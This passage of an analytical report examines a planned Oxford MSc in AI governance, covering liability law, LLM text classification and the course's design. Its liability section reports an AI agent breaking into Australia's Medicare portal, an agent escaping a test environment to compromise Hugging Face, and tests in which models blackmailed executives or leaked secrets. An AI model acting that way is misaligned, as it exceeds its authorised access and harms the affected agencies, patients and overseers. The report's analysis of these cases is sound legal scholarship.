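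OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs, which suggests that nobody noticed it when it happened. OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and used an e-mail address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

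Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent took non-public as well as public files. It is less certain that patients' records were safe. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to personal information. Albanese was similarly cautious, adding "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth also reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

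A person who did this deliberately could go to prison. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the offender intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. An employee who asked for research on medical spending probably had neither that intent nor that knowledge.

Australian prosecutors have another option, because the Code allows a court to find a company at fault if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. They could point to the missing safeguards and to any earlier break-ins that managers had ignored. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* describes another break-in that OpenAI reported, in which an agent escaped from a test environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. But OpenAI published that report on 21 July, a month after the Medicare breach, so prosecutors would need evidence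 of what it knew by 19 June.

Negligence depends more on what OpenAI should have foreseen than on what it knew. Researchers at Anthropic had shown a year earlier that AI agents can misbehave in pursuit of a goal. The Law Commission describes their tests of 16 models, some of which blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets even when told not to. A careful company could therefore have foreseen that an agent without the usual safeguards might break into something. Causation also looks fairly easy to prove, since OpenAI explained in its own e-mail what the agent did.

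The loss is the harder problem, because nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Services Australia spent staff time investigating the breach and securing the site, but Australian courts, like English ones, are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence. OpenAI could also argue that the agency had to fix the security hole anyway and was partly to blame for running a public website that let strangers execute commands on it. A patient whose medical history had leaked would have a more serious complaint, but there is no evidence so far that this has happened to anyone.

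Product liability doesn't help, even though Australian consumer law counts software as goods. OpenAI was itself using the agent rather than supplying it to a customer, and the agent injured nobody and damaged no household property. The EU's revised directive wouldn't cover the agency's costs either. Contract is also unpromising because OpenAI was not doing this research for Services Australia.

OpenAI is still the party that most clearly ought to answer for the breach. It ran the agent, decided which safeguards to leave off, and kept the records that later showed what had happened. Services Australia should answer for the weakness in its website and the unread e-mail. But OpenAI may owe little under existing rules, mainly because the agent did so little damage.

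A simpler rule, like the one for self-driving cars, could make whoever runs an agent pay for the damage from any break-in, whatever they intended, and report the break-in within days of finding it. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and the breach has strengthened its case for doing so.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

Some people would close the gaps by treating the AI system itself as a legal person that can be held responsible. A legal person can hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts and be sued, but it doesn't have to be human. Companies are legal persons, and the Law Commission notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand also have a form of legal personality.

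The European Parliament raised the idea of legal personhood for robots in February 2017, but the EU never enacted it. A group of experts, including AI researchers, objected in an open letter that giving robots this status would be ethically and legally inappropriate.

The Law Commission gives three arguments in favour. People harmed by an AI system would always have a defendant to sue, developers might innovate more if they were not liable for everything their systems did, and the systems might behave more safely to avoid liability. The last argument is rather speculative, because an AI system will avoid fines only if it has been trained to, and a developer who can do that could train it to avoid the harm instead.

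Suing an AI system is also of little use if it has no money. If the Medicare agent had been a legal person, Services Australia could have sued it, but the agent could not have paid damages unless OpenAI had given it funds. The Law Commission worries that companies could use AI systems as "liability shields". For example, a developer might release a risky agent that holds only £1,000 and direct victims' claims to the agent.

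Pope Leo XIV made a moral version of this objection on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). In the Medicare case, people at OpenAI chose to run the agent without the usual safeguards, and a judgment against the agent would draw attention away from that choice.

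Giving an AI system legal personality doesn't have to free humans from liability, however. An employee is a legal person, yet under vicarious liability an employer often has to pay for harm that the employee does at work. The taskforce concluded that vicarious liability can't apply to an AI system's own actions because the system isn't a legal person. If it became one, judges could perhaps treat it like an employee and make the company pay, even when nobody at the company had been careless.

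That is a better argument for legal personality than the prospect of having another defendant to sue, but Parliament could get the same result by making companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause. It would then not have to decide which systems qualify as persons, how they would hold money, or whether to judge their carelessness against a human professional or another machine. Personality might still be useful if an agent kept operating after its owner disappeared or went bankrupt, but compulsory insurance would deal with much of that problem, as it already does for cars.

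## Teaching lawyers and political scientists to use AI methods, 2025–2026

The MSc's computational stream covers computational social science, the study of society with programs that analyse large amounts of data or text. It is meant to teach students enough to help count the errors public bodies make, which needs to happen before lawyers argue about who should answer for them. South Wales Police, for example, couldn't say whether their facial recognition software was biased, and a council that misreads one hospital letter may not know how many others it has misread.

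Oxford's Faculty of Law says students will learn about machine learning, data and large language models, and practise turning legal and political problems into questions a computer can help to answer. They will use existing tools and begin to develop their own, partly in supervised computer labs. The aim is to let them work confidently with technical teams, "not to turn every student into a computer scientist". The course page doesn't name any programming language or software.

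### The Centre for Advanced Social Science Methods

Oxford launched the Centre for Advanced Social Science Methods (CASSM) in October 2025 to develop research methods and share them between disciplines. It brings together DPIR, the Faculty of Law, the Oxford Internet Institute and the departments of Economics, Sociology, and Social Policy and Intervention. CASSM's website also lists Nuffield College as a partner. The centre has secured £6.5 million since its launch, according to *DPIR proudly supporting the Centre for Advanced Social Science Methods (CASSM)*. Ansell is its first director, with a term from 2025 to 2030.

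According to CASSM's *Research Infrastructure*, the centre's researchers use interviews and ethnography as well as AI. Its lab also runs experiments with human participants, building on the work of an earlier Oxford centre. In July 2026 CASSM supported a five-day summer school on language models, where six research teams took part in a challenge on survey responses. The school was in its fourth year, so it is older than CASSM. The centre's website still lists its own courses in programming, text analysis and experimental design as "coming soon".

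CASSM's part in the MSc is unclear, and Oxford hasn't said whether the centre's staff will teach the students. In December 2025 the faculty expected the degree to involve close work with the centre, but CASSM appears on the course page only in Ansell's job title. The degree and the centre will have the same director, and both will involve language models.

### Classifying 32,462 refugee decisions

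Researchers in this field often have a language model sort thousands of documents into categories, then count the results. A Canadian law professor did this in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (Rehaag, 2026).

In March 2026 Canada stopped giving a tribunal hearing to people who claim refugee protection more than a year after they first enter the country. An immigration officer assesses the risk to them instead, usually on paper. The government argued that genuine refugees claim promptly. Critics replied that late claimants are often fleeing persecution over their gender or sexual orientation, and need time before they can talk about it. This dispute led Rehaag to study whether claims based on gender or sexual orientation are more common among late claims than prompt ones, and whether late claimants with such claims win more often than other late claimants when they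 challenge a refusal.

The model needed exact definitions, and writing them required knowledge of refugee law much more than of computing. Rehaag defined a claim as late if it was made more than a year after the person first entered Canada in any status, even on a visit years earlier, because the new law counts time that way. A claim made at the border was timely even if the decision gave no date. Decisions that didn't settle the matter went into a third category, "unclear". Rehaag also had to define gender-based persecution, and included forced marriage and forced sterilisation.

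Rehaag collected 32,462 published decisions from 2006 to 2025, of which 28,852 were relevant. They aren't typical of all refugee claims, since one source publishes only successful claims and another mostly refusals. Rehaag therefore compared decisions within each source and didn't try to estimate how many claims succeed overall.

Rehaag used Qwen3.5, a fairly small model that anyone can download, to keep down the cost of labelling the decisions. It labelled 30,467 of them in about 17 hours on one server. Other researchers can run exactly the same model later, which they often can't do with a commercial one.

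Before the full run, Rehaag tested the small model on 600 decisions drawn at random. People usually label such a check set. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of UK employment tribunals, used 1,128 claims labelled by a human expert. Rehaag instead had Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, label the 600 decisions and note the passage supporting each answer. Rehaag used half of the decisions to improve the small model's instructions and kept the other half back, because instructions that fit one set of examples may work less well on new ones.

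The two models agreed on 99.8% of outcomes, 96% of the grounds for claims and 91% of the timing. The small model classified 37 of the stronger model's 46 late claims as late, along with two others. Because two AI systems can agree and both be wrong, Rehaag also read 125 decisions from the full run and rejected the model's answer on only two. This check is limited evidence because Rehaag was the only reviewer, knew the expected findings, and accepted any answer that was a reasonable reading of the decision.

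Rehaag found a more serious problem in the study's text filter, which selected Federal Court decisions that named either of two refugee tribunals. Among 50 excluded decisions, Rehaag found a refugee case that mentioned only the board to which both tribunals belong. A wider filter added 1,995 decisions, 397 of them relevant.

Gender or sexual orientation was involved in 41.5% of late claims, compared with 31.1% of timely ones. Among late claimants who appealed to the tribunal, 28% of those with such claims succeeded, compared with 19% of the others. These results support the critics. But late claims on other grounds did worse than timely claims on those grounds, which fits the government's view. The model couldn't determine the timing of 27% of the decisions.

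### Correcting a wrong count

A model's errors can distort a count, but the count can be corrected. Suppose a student uses a model to count how many of 1,000 tribunal decisions involve an automated tool, such as a council's scoring system. The true number is 200. The model finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the other 800.

| | Tool involved | No tool involved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the decision | 180 | 160 | 340 |
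| Model doesn't flag it | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model flags 340 decisions, or 34%, when the true share is 20%. It misses few of the real cases, but nearly half of its flags are false because there are four times as many decisions without a tool as with one.

The student can correct the total without finding out which flags are false. If x is the true share, the model flags 90% of x and 20% of the rest, so 0.34 = 0.90x + 0.20(1 − x). Solving this gives:

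x = (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20

The 0.80 is the share of decisions without a tool that the model correctly classifies as having none. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. In Rehaag's study, the small model classed 8.5% of the decisions as late. If the stronger model's answers were right, applying the formula would raise this to about 10%.

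In practice the student has to estimate the error rates by reading some of the decisions. A random sample of 200 should contain about 40 with a tool and 160 without. By chance, the model might wrongly flag 15% of those 160 instead of 20%, and the formula would then give 25% as the share of decisions with a tool, instead of 20%. If it wrongly flagged 25%, the formula would give 14%. The student would do better to count the 40 tool cases in the sample, which also gives 20%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points rather than 7.

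The formula is more useful when the student already knows the error rates from earlier work and wants to apply them to new decisions, but this assumes that the rates are the same for the new decisions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's error rates on 164 pairs of peer-review comments and used them to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges that it relied on this assumption.

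A bad model can make the correction useless. If it caught 60% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 50% of the rest, the correction would divide by only 0.10, so a small error in either rate would change the answer greatly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. Rare categories are also difficult. If only one decision in 1,000 involved a tool, a model that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would produce about as many false flags as correct ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this problem for harmful content online.

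Comparisons between groups can be wrong even after the student corrects the figures. Suppose 20% of decisions in each of two tribunals involve a tool, and the model finds 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other decisions in one tribunal but 10% in the second, perhaps because the first tribunal's judges mention computers more often. In total, it flags 34% of decisions in the first and 26% in the second. If the student corrects both figures with the average false-positive rate of 15%, they become about 25% and 15%, which widens a difference that doesn't exist. The student needs a separate check set for each tribunal.

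Newer methods start from a random sample that people have labelled. In the first example, the model would flag about 68 of the 200 sampled decisions and a person would find 40. The model's figure is 14 percentage points too high, so subtracting 14 points from its 34% estimate gives 20%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two methods of this kind, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, which researchers can also use to study how several factors are related. With a model this inaccurate, they would gain little over counting the sample by hand, but a better model would make the answer much more precise.

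### How often the labels mislead researchers

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from human labels with the one from the models' labels.

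The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. With GPT-4o, researchers would have found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They would have missed 32% of the real differences and got the direction wrong in another 4%. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some judgements of political ideology.

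A dishonest researcher could do much worse by choosing among the models and a few versions of the instructions. Baumann and colleagues were able to produce a statistically significant result this way for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference.

For the 31% figure, Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a tiny change in a borderline result could count as an error. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they also occurred well away from it. All the models in the study date from before mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable.

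Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) are more optimistic in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They and 13 models, including GPT-5.5, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, agreement among the humans was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, agreement among the humans was 0.28, and most models scored at least as high.

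Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many apparent errors come from ambiguous texts or rules. When they rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. But the humans hadn't trained together or discussed difficult cases, so matching them is a fairly weak test.

Good agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that even a few errors can bias a result if they are more common in one of the groups being compared, as in the two tribunals.

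*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) shows that changing the model could still reverse the direction of a finding, even though the models tested included GPT-5.5. One of its three datasets consisted of politicians' tweets, labelled as civil or uncivil. For 46% of the tweets, at least one of six models was wrong. The five large language models among them were all wrong about the same 10%, so a majority vote would not have corrected those labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that a hand-labelled sample could correct the final results but made them less precise, and that combining several models recovered much of the lost precision.

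The 31% is therefore probably too high for the best models of late 2026, but researchers still need to check their labels, and human labels are useful for this. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels without model labels kept false discoveries to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed the two without a correction. However, such a small sample misses many real differences.

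### How much technical skill governance needs

AI agents now write most routine code, so a student could describe the tribunal study to one and soon have a working program. It is reasonable to ask why a future regulator should spend part of an expensive year learning computational methods.

Those who think understanding is enough can point out that most of the mistakes described above are not programming mistakes. A student who forgets about false flags, or corrects the figures for two tribunals with one average rate, will get the wrong answer even if the code is correct. The officer in the Bridges case who saw no bias also needed to know statistics rather than programming.

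Skill in wording instructions for a model also seems to matter less than many people expect. In Baumann and colleagues' analysis, instruction style accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain. Nakamura and colleagues found that clear rules for each category mattered more than prompting techniques. Lawyers have plenty of practice writing definitions with exceptions. Software for the newer corrections already exists, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes worked examples. All this fits the Oxford team's 2021 conclusion that lawyers need to break legal problems into steps more than they need to program.

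Rehaag's study is good evidence for this side. Rehaag disclosed using generative AI for tasks including "data extraction" and "coding", which could mean either programming or labelling. The faulty filter worked exactly as instructed. Rehaag found the problem by checking excluded decisions and recognising a refugee case.

The opposing view is that people who can't build a system can't properly check it, because some faults don't show in the results. Suppose the program in the tribunal study fails on the 60 longest decisions and records each failure as "no tool". Long decisions may well be the ones that discuss a tool in most detail, so the count would be too low, but every label the student looked at could still seem sensible. Finding the fault requires asking what the program does when the model gives no answer. Rehaag reports that 23 decisions needed a second attempt and that one very long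 judgment had to be shortened, but a reader who had never run such a program might not think to ask about such failures.

A second agent asked to inspect the code might well find the fault, but if the two agents disagree, a student who can't follow either one's explanation has no good way to tell which is right. An official questioning a supplier has the same difficulty, and the supplier also wants to make a sale.

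The opposing view is right about teams but too strong for individuals. A regulator investigating a scoring system needs at least one person who can read the code and run it on new cases. The lawyer on the team needs to know what to ask about, such as the error rate for each group, how the check set was chosen, and what happened to the cases that failed. Oxford's aim of building confidence rather than training computer scientists seems about right for that lawyer, if the labs involve real work.

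Students would probably learn more about those questions from building one small classifier, with an agent writing most of the code, than from a lecture. They should label a few hundred decisions themselves before seeing the model's answers, to discover how often their own definitions are unclear. Tutors could also hand out a finished study with one fault planted in the definitions and another in the code, and ask mixed teams to find both.

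## The programme as published, August to December 2026

The computing classes make up one of the MSc's three core streams. *Lead the governance of AI*, a page by Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes all three, along with the electives, the admissions criteria and the people in charge. The faculty added the fees between August and 10 September 2026 but otherwise left the page's outline of the degree unchanged.

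### The first stream and the electives

The first stream covers the legal, political, ethical and institutional questions that AI raises. Students will practise analysing regulation, interpreting law and designing institutions, then apply these skills to examples of AI in law, government and society. They will also compare how different countries govern AI. For example, a class might compare who pays for harm when nobody was careless under the UK's rules on self-driving cars and the EU's rules on faulty software.

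The faculty lists ten things students should be able to do by the end of the year. DPIR's influence is clearest in the one about the "political economy" of AI, which means how AI affects public institutions, markets and public opinion, and how they affect it. For example, a government that wants technology companies to build data centres may hesitate to regulate those companies. A lawyer who can explain what a weak statute requires still needs some political science to explain why Parliament passed it.

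Students will also choose electives from an approved list of courses in the Faculty of Law or DPIR. Oxford will confirm the list each year. It hasn't said how many electives each student will take. Some law courses may be open only to people who have studied law before.

### The Capstone Project

In the Capstone Project, a mixed team chooses a real problem in law, governance or society and develops "an AI or computational response". Possible subjects include access to justice, public administration and legal practice. The faculty lists seven stages: defining the problem, planning the research, designing a response around its users, building it, testing it, presenting it and reflecting on the work. Tutors will give feedback throughout, and industry mentors will support the teams.

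Suppose a team wants to help families whom a council has refused housing. In defining the problem, the students might narrow it to refusals that ignore medical evidence. Their research design could be to collect 100 refusal letters and the documents each family submitted. To design for users, they would talk to families and housing advisers, and might learn that many people read the council's letters on a phone or in their second language. They could then build a program that compares a refusal with the family's documents and points out evidence the council didn't mention. They would test it on letters they hadn't used while building it, and count the evidence it missed and its false alarms. Finally, they would present the program and reflect on what they should have done differently.

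That would be a useful exercise, but the rule that every response must be computational is odd for a degree on governance. The team might find that the council ignores medical letters because its application form has nowhere to mention them. A new form would then help more families than a program, but it's not clear that the team could submit a form, or a draft regulation or contract clause, although many graduates will do that sort of drafting. The committee that runs the degree could easily solve this by accepting a well-argued case against building anything.

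The faculty promises "balanced" teams, but the balance will depend on who enrols. The Law and Computer Science course guarantees a balance by taking equal numbers from each subject. The MSc won't require experience with data, and the Department of Computer Science isn't one of the two departments running it. If a class of 30 included only five people with technical training, each team of six would get one. An AI agent could write most of the code for such a team, but only one member would be able to check it properly.

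### Teaching and assessment

Oxford plans to teach the course through lectures, seminars, small-group tutorials, computer labs, project work and mentoring. Assessment will test legal and policy analysis, technical understanding, practical application, teamwork and reflection. The faculty hasn't said how much of the assessment will depend on exams, essays or the Capstone Project.

The outline doesn't mention a dissertation. This may disappoint people who want to go on to a doctorate, one of the groups the faculty wants to attract. Universities choosing doctoral students look for evidence that applicants can do research alone, which a group project only weakly provides. A long individual essay in one of the electives would partly make up for the lack of a dissertation.

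An Oxford degree's examination regulations are the binding rules on what students must take and how examiners will assess them. The university announces new regulations in its official journal. The journal's 23 July issue, Oxford University Gazette (2026), contained none for the MSc, and neither did an earlier list of the year's new rules, Oxford University's *Changes to Examination Regulations*.

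This doesn't mean the degree is behind schedule. According to *Changes in Examination Regulations to the University Gazette*, the university approved the rules for another joint degree, the part-time MSc in Applied Financial Economics, in June 2025, for students starting in autumn 2026. It announced them that September. On the same timetable, the rules for the MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence would have come out in September 2026 at the earliest.

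### Who may apply, and when

Applicants will need a strong academic record in any of a wide range of disciplines. They won't need a law degree. Experience with data or in a relevant job may help but probably won't be essential. Applicants will have to show an interest in where AI, law and governance meet and a willingness to work with people from other fields.

The faculty hopes to attract lawyers, civil servants, regulators, consultants, technology graduates and people changing careers, but it doesn't offer the degree part-time or online. A regulator with a job in London or Manchester would have to resign or get a year's leave. Those who can't do either could take a short online course like the ones Oxford already runs for lawyers.

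In its August announcement, Oxford's Faculty of Law said that applications would "open soon". On 20 August, DPIR still described them as "opening soon" in *A new MSc where you can lead the governance of AI*. On 10 September, the law faculty was inviting people to register their interest and said the official requirements and deadlines would appear on the university's graduate admissions website.

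The MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence did not appear to have a page on Oxford's admissions site by early December, though Oxford could add one at any time. DPIR's *MSc in Politics of Global Challenges* already has one. Anyone can use the university's *Sign up to receive emails about entry in 2027-28* page to get general e-mails, including notice of when applications open. Since many Oxford master's degrees have deadlines in December or January, it would be safer to check the admissions site every week or so as well.

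Staffing may partly explain the wait. On 29 July the faculty advertised for someone to set up the degree's admissions, examinations and committee work (*Senior Course Administrator in MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It planned interviews for the week of 7 September, so the new administrator could hardly have started before mid-September.

The course page left these gaps on 10 September:

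| | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Core streams | Short descriptions | Timetable, reading lists, share of the year for each |
| Electives | The two departments offering them | The courses, how many each student takes |
| Capstone Project | Stages and possible subjects | Team size, marking, names of mentors |
| Assessment | The abilities it will test | Exams, essays and their weights |
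| Admissions | General criteria | Required grades, English test scores, deadlines, number of places |

Oxford limits the Law and Computer Science course to five project teams because the exercise is hard to run with more. Unless the MSc hires more tutors or finds more mentors, it could face the same limit, which could restrict the number of places.

### Who runs the degree

Ansell and Williams are the course directors. A committee drawn equally from the two departments will oversee admissions, teaching, assessment, student support and later changes to the degree. Student representatives will also contribute.

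Equal numbers stop either department from outvoting the other, but they also make ties possible, and the faculty doesn't say who has a casting vote. The faculty names two course directors, Ansell and Williams, but its description of the committee refers to "a Course Director", so they may take turns.

The external Advisory Board can advise on the course's "general policy and direction" and raise its profile outside Oxford. The faculty gives the board no authority over admissions, teaching or marks, which are the committee's responsibility. Judging by the course page, the committee does not have to follow the board's advice.

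Richard Susskind chairs the board. He advises the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, on information technology. Three of the other nine members have backgrounds in the courts or regulation:

- Sir Ernest Ryder is a former appeal judge who was also in charge of the tribunals.
- Julia Black, an Oxford professor of law and regulation, is a non-executive director of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms.
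- Sofia Adams-Bhatti has worked for the same regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Law Society.

Four members work for businesses that sell legal services or develop AI. Conor Griffin works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Shruti Ajitsaria heads Fuse, the law firm A&O Shearman's centre for working with technology companies. Another member is in charge of knowledge and expertise at Ashurst, another global law firm, and used to be director of knowledge at the Government Legal Department. The fourth founded Starling Trust Sciences, which develops AI products for analysing organisations' culture.

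The last two are a co-founder of the Law and Computer Science course and the lawyer who chairs its panel of mentors. The lawyer previously held senior posts at the law firms Baker McKenzie and Dentons.

The board is only partly external. At least four of its ten members hold positions at Oxford: Susskind is a visiting professor, Ryder and Black are heads of colleges, and the chair of the mentors is a visiting lecturer. According to the course page, four of the ten helped with the Law and Computer Science course or the research behind it. Their knowledge of what has worked in Oxford is valuable, but they are less likely than outsiders to tell the directors that the design is wrong. The faculty describes nobody on the board as a political scientist, even though DPIR is responsible for half of the degree.

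### One year for three disciplines

A year is not long enough to learn law, politics and computing in depth. An English master's degree normally takes about 1,800 hours of study, including reading and writing. Students who divided that equally among the three streams and the electives would spend about 450 hours on each. A three-year bachelor's degree takes about 3,600 hours, so a lawyer would study computational methods for about an eighth of the time needed for a bachelor's degree.

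The faculty promises only "a shared vocabulary" and enough technical confidence to work with specialists. Students will arrive with a degree, so most will already have enough depth in one field and need only a working knowledge of the others. Someone who has studied law for three years could learn enough statistics in 450 hours to question a supplier's error rates.

The design works less well for people new to law who want to learn a lot of it. Suppose a computer scientist joins the MSc to become a regulator. The first stream would introduce regulation, and an elective in administrative law would be the obvious next step. But if that elective requires previous legal study, the student may have to choose a politics course instead. The requirement makes some sense, because a tutor can't explain what a statute is to one student while discussing a difficult judgment with another. Oxford could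 still offer one law elective for beginners, or a few weeks of preparation before term.

Mixed classes also make it hard to set the right pace. Lawyers may be bored by an introduction to judicial review that the programmers find difficult, and the reverse will happen in the labs. On the Law and Computer Science course, the departments deal with this partly by giving law students their own tutorials and computer scientists their own classes on essay writing. The MSc will need something similar, and its planned small-group tutorials leave room for it.

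### Will the syllabus be out of date?

The first students will arrive more than a year after Oxford announced the degree and finish in 2028. The law is likely to change before they finish, because the government plans to bring the rest of the self-driving car rules into force in the second half of 2027. The Law Commission also expects to finish its work on product liability late that year.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators but nobody to coordinate them, and called for immediate action. The government had two months to respond. If ministers accept the criticism and introduce a bill, students in autumn 2027 might be learning rules that Parliament is about to replace.

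The published outline can hardly go out of date, because it doesn't mention any statutes or AI models. Whether the course stays current depends on the reading lists, which lecturers can change quickly. Oxford also makes larger changes to its courses fairly routinely. The July issue of the Oxford University Gazette, for example, announced new elective options for the MSc in Law and Finance, and changes to the research methods, options and thesis of the MSc in Migration Studies.

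Technology is the harder part to keep current. In 2019 every team on the Law and Computer Science course had to use a blockchain. By the second year teams could use language software instead, a quick change, but the first year's students had already spent five months on blockchain. It would be sensible for the MSc to choose its software in the summer of 2027 and teach methods that don't depend on it. For example, the formula for correcting a wrong count dates from 1978 and works just as well with a language model, and judicial review has remained in use through many changes in the machinery of government.

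### Industry on the Advisory Board

Griffin probably knows things about AI companies that few academics can find out, such as how a laboratory decides a model is ready for release, or which proposed rules its engineers would find impossible to follow. Future regulators should hear this from an insider. Ajitsaria and the director from Ashurst can explain what companies ask their lawyers about AI, and many graduates will go on to answer those questions.

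These members also have employers with an interest in what regulators believe. Google would lose money if governments made AI developers pay for all the harm their systems cause, and large law firms earn much of their income from corporate clients. This can affect a syllabus even if everyone acts in good faith. Someone from an AI company will naturally think of a session on how companies write their own safety policies, while a tenants' adviser might think of one on how to challenge a computer's decision without a lawyer. The board has no tenants' adviser and nobody from a trade union. Adams-Bhatti, who published a report on AI in the justice system with the human rights organisation JUSTICE, comes closest to representing the people whom AI systems judge.

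Oxford hasn't answered this criticism publicly. It would probably argue that the board only advises, that a single DeepMind employee can't control ten people, and that a degree that kept companies away would produce naive regulators. It could add that it has been strict about more serious conflicts. In 2021 it told Dafoe that he couldn't combine his Oxford post with a senior role at DeepMind.

That defence is convincing about the board. The industry mentors deserve more attention, because they will talk to students who are still shaping their projects. Suppose a team's mentor works for a company whose chatbot gives tenants legal advice, and the team wants to measure how often that advice is wrong. The mentor might suggest a more "constructive" project, such as improving the chatbot, and students who hope for a job there may well agree.

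Oxford could easily reduce this risk by publishing the interests of board members and mentors and letting teams change mentors without giving a reason. It could also recruit some mentors from charities and regulators. The course page mentions no rules on conflicts of interest.

### The missing subject of catastrophic risk

The September outline refers to the "risks" of AI in general terms. It doesn't mention safety tests of advanced models or the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. This is surprising because Bostrom and Dafoe did much of their work on the subject at Oxford. Others in Oxford were also addressing it that autumn. Osborne and Barez called for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI, and Mittelstadt and Wachter responded to AI companies' warnings about existential risk.

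The omission may not mean much, because the outline names very few specific topics. It doesn't mention facial recognition or self-driving cars either. A course that compares how countries govern AI would also almost certainly cover the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce "systemic" risks.

Students who have read the Act may still be unable to judge a safety test. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused all 300 dangerous requests in a trial. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, and at that rate the model would help with about 10,000 of every million such requests. A regulator would also need to ask who chose the requests and whether they were as cunning as a real attacker's. The computing stream should give students the statistics they need, and one lab session on a safety test would show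 them how to apply them.

Electives could fill part of the gap. A DPIR course on international security might cover arms races and treaties, which Dafoe treated as central to the politics of AI. A law course on regulation might compare AI with aviation or nuclear power, but neither course would teach students much about how AI models fail.

An AI governance module in Oxford University's Professional Master's programme covers some of this. It teaches students to identify the "key risks and failure modes of AI systems" and to evaluate ways of reducing them. The module is mainly for organisations adopting AI, and MSc students, whose electives come only from Law and DPIR, can't take it. Letting them take one course from the Department of Computer Science would help, and the faculty already has a partnership with that department.

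## Costs, rival degrees and jobs for applicants in 2026–27

UK students on the MSc will pay £34,850 in fees for 2027–28, and overseas students £52,630. The University of Oxford's *Living costs* page estimates that a single graduate student needs between £1,405 and £2,105 a month on top of fees in 2026–27, about half for accommodation. The university suggests allowing for increases of around 4% a year, so the first students would need roughly £17,500 to £26,300 for living costs over their 12 months.

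| | UK student | Overseas student |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | £34,850 | £52,630 |
| Living costs for 12 months | £17,500–£26,300 | £17,500–£26,300 |
| Total | £52,400–£61,100 | £70,200–£78,900 |
| Yearly rise in take-home pay needed to recover the total in five years | £10,500–£12,200 | £14,000–£15,800 |
| The same, in ten years | £5,200–£6,100 | £7,000–£7,900 |

The totals leave out interest on loans, travel to Oxford and the cost of supporting a partner or child. Students who need a visa must also pay for it and for the immigration health surcharge. The Home Office charges students on a 12-month master's for a year and a half of the surcharge, in advance. At 2025 rates, the visa and surcharge together came to about £1,700.

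At 2025–26 rates, an employee in England on the basic rate of tax keeps 72p of each extra pound, after 20% income tax and 8% national insurance. To recover the lower UK total in five years, a graduate would need to take home £10,500 more a year. For someone on £35,000, that means a pre-tax rise of about £14,600, or 42%. Over ten years, a rise of 21% would be enough. These rises must be in addition to any the person would have had without the degree, and graduates repaying student loans would need larger ones.

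For people who leave a job to study, the main costs are the fee and the wages they give up, since they would have paid for food and rent anyway. Someone on a £35,000 salary would lose about £28,700 in take-home pay, bringing the total with the fee to about £63,600. To recover that, they would need to take home an extra £12,700 a year for five years or £6,400 a year for ten.

### Help with the cost

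Oxford's Faculty of Law has promised details of scholarships but had not listed any for the MSc by September 2026. The university expected to offer more than 1,100 full or partial graduate scholarships for 2026–27, according to its *MSc in Artificial Intelligence for Business* page. It considers applicants for most of these automatically if they apply by the January deadline and receive an offer. If the law faculty's MSc follows the same rule, applicants who miss that deadline could lose the chance of a scholarship worth far more than the application fee.

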